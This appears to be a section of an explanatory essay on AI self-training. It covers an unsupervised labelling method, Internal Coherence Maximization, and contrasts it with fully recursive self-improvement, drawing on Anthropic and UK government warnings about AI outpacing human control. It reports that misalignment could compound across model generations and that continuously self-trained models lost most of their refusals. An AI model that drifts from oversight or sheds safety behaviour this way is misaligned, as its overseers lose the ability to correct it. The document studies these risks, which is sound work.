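### Consistency in place of labels

Doing without human judgement can be an advantage when people can't judge the answers well. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label examples themselves, deciding for instance whether a solution was correct or which of two replies was more helpful. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for the labels that fit together best. For a set D of questions $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

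$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label when its prompt contains all the other labelled examples. I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the sum and I(D). Without I(D), giving every question the same label could score well, because identical labels are easy to predict. I(D) lowers the score when identical labels contradict each other. For example, the answer can't be yes to both "Is reply A better than reply B?" and "Is reply B better than reply A?"

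The search begins with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping the changes that raise the score. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels. On tests of mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, this worked about as well as training on the correct labels and better than training on labels from crowdworkers.

Majority-vote training also rewards consistency, and it collapsed when the model learned to give the same answer to almost every question. Wen and colleagues' method blocks that shortcut because the search changes only the labels, while the model used to score their fit keeps the same parameters.

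The method works only for concepts that the pretrained model already represents clearly. When Wen and colleagues invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing. It also works poorly on long inputs, since many examples have to fit into one prompt. A deeper risk is that labels can be consistent but wrong. A model that had learned a coherent but false medical theory could label every question according to that theory and get a high score. The good results on truthfulness are encouraging because that test is built around common misconceptions, but researchers needed the right answers to confirm them.

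People keep more influence here than in the basic loop because they decide what the labels mean and which combinations count as contradictions. This lets them state part of what they want without judging individual answers.

### How this differs from AI that builds itself

The public debate about self-improving AI is mostly about something much broader than a model that trains on its own answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Such a system would have to choose research problems, write training code and interpret experiments. The basic loop is a fixed program that does none of this, and its gains in mathematics levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

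Anthropic considers full recursive self-improvement possible but not inevitable. It reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. In an earlier project, agents based on Claude studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, although the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents had a clear outside measure of success, which reward-free self-training lacks.

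Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. It also thinks capable, well-aligned models might find better ways to align the next ones. The company wants the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and expects that it would slow down itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

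The British government takes a similar view of the general risk. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) warns of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, and proposes international agreement on four guardrails: people should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua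 Bengio chaired, also warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict the risks a model poses in use.

To check reward-free self-training independently, an outside expert would need the starting model, the questions, the sampling settings and some of the versions saved during training, as well as the finished model. The generated text alone may not be enough to show what changed.

Roe and colleagues are less worried that bad traits will compound. They conclude from their fine-tuning experiments that the worst that reliably happens is that a new generation shows a trait as strongly as the previous one did. They also think the loss of coherence acts as a deterrent, since a developer is unlikely to release a model that writes strings of emojis. They make an exception for repeated preference training without restarts.

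Their evidence supports this for traits planted in fairly small models that restart from the same point each time. It is less reassuring about continuous training, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models lost most of their refusals while still writing fluently. The training signal in those experiments came from a remark in the teacher's prompt, and freezing the teacher prevented the loss. Both sets of results suggest that developers should worry more about a training signal that keeps changing the model in the same direction, with nothing to counteract it, than about self-generated text itself.
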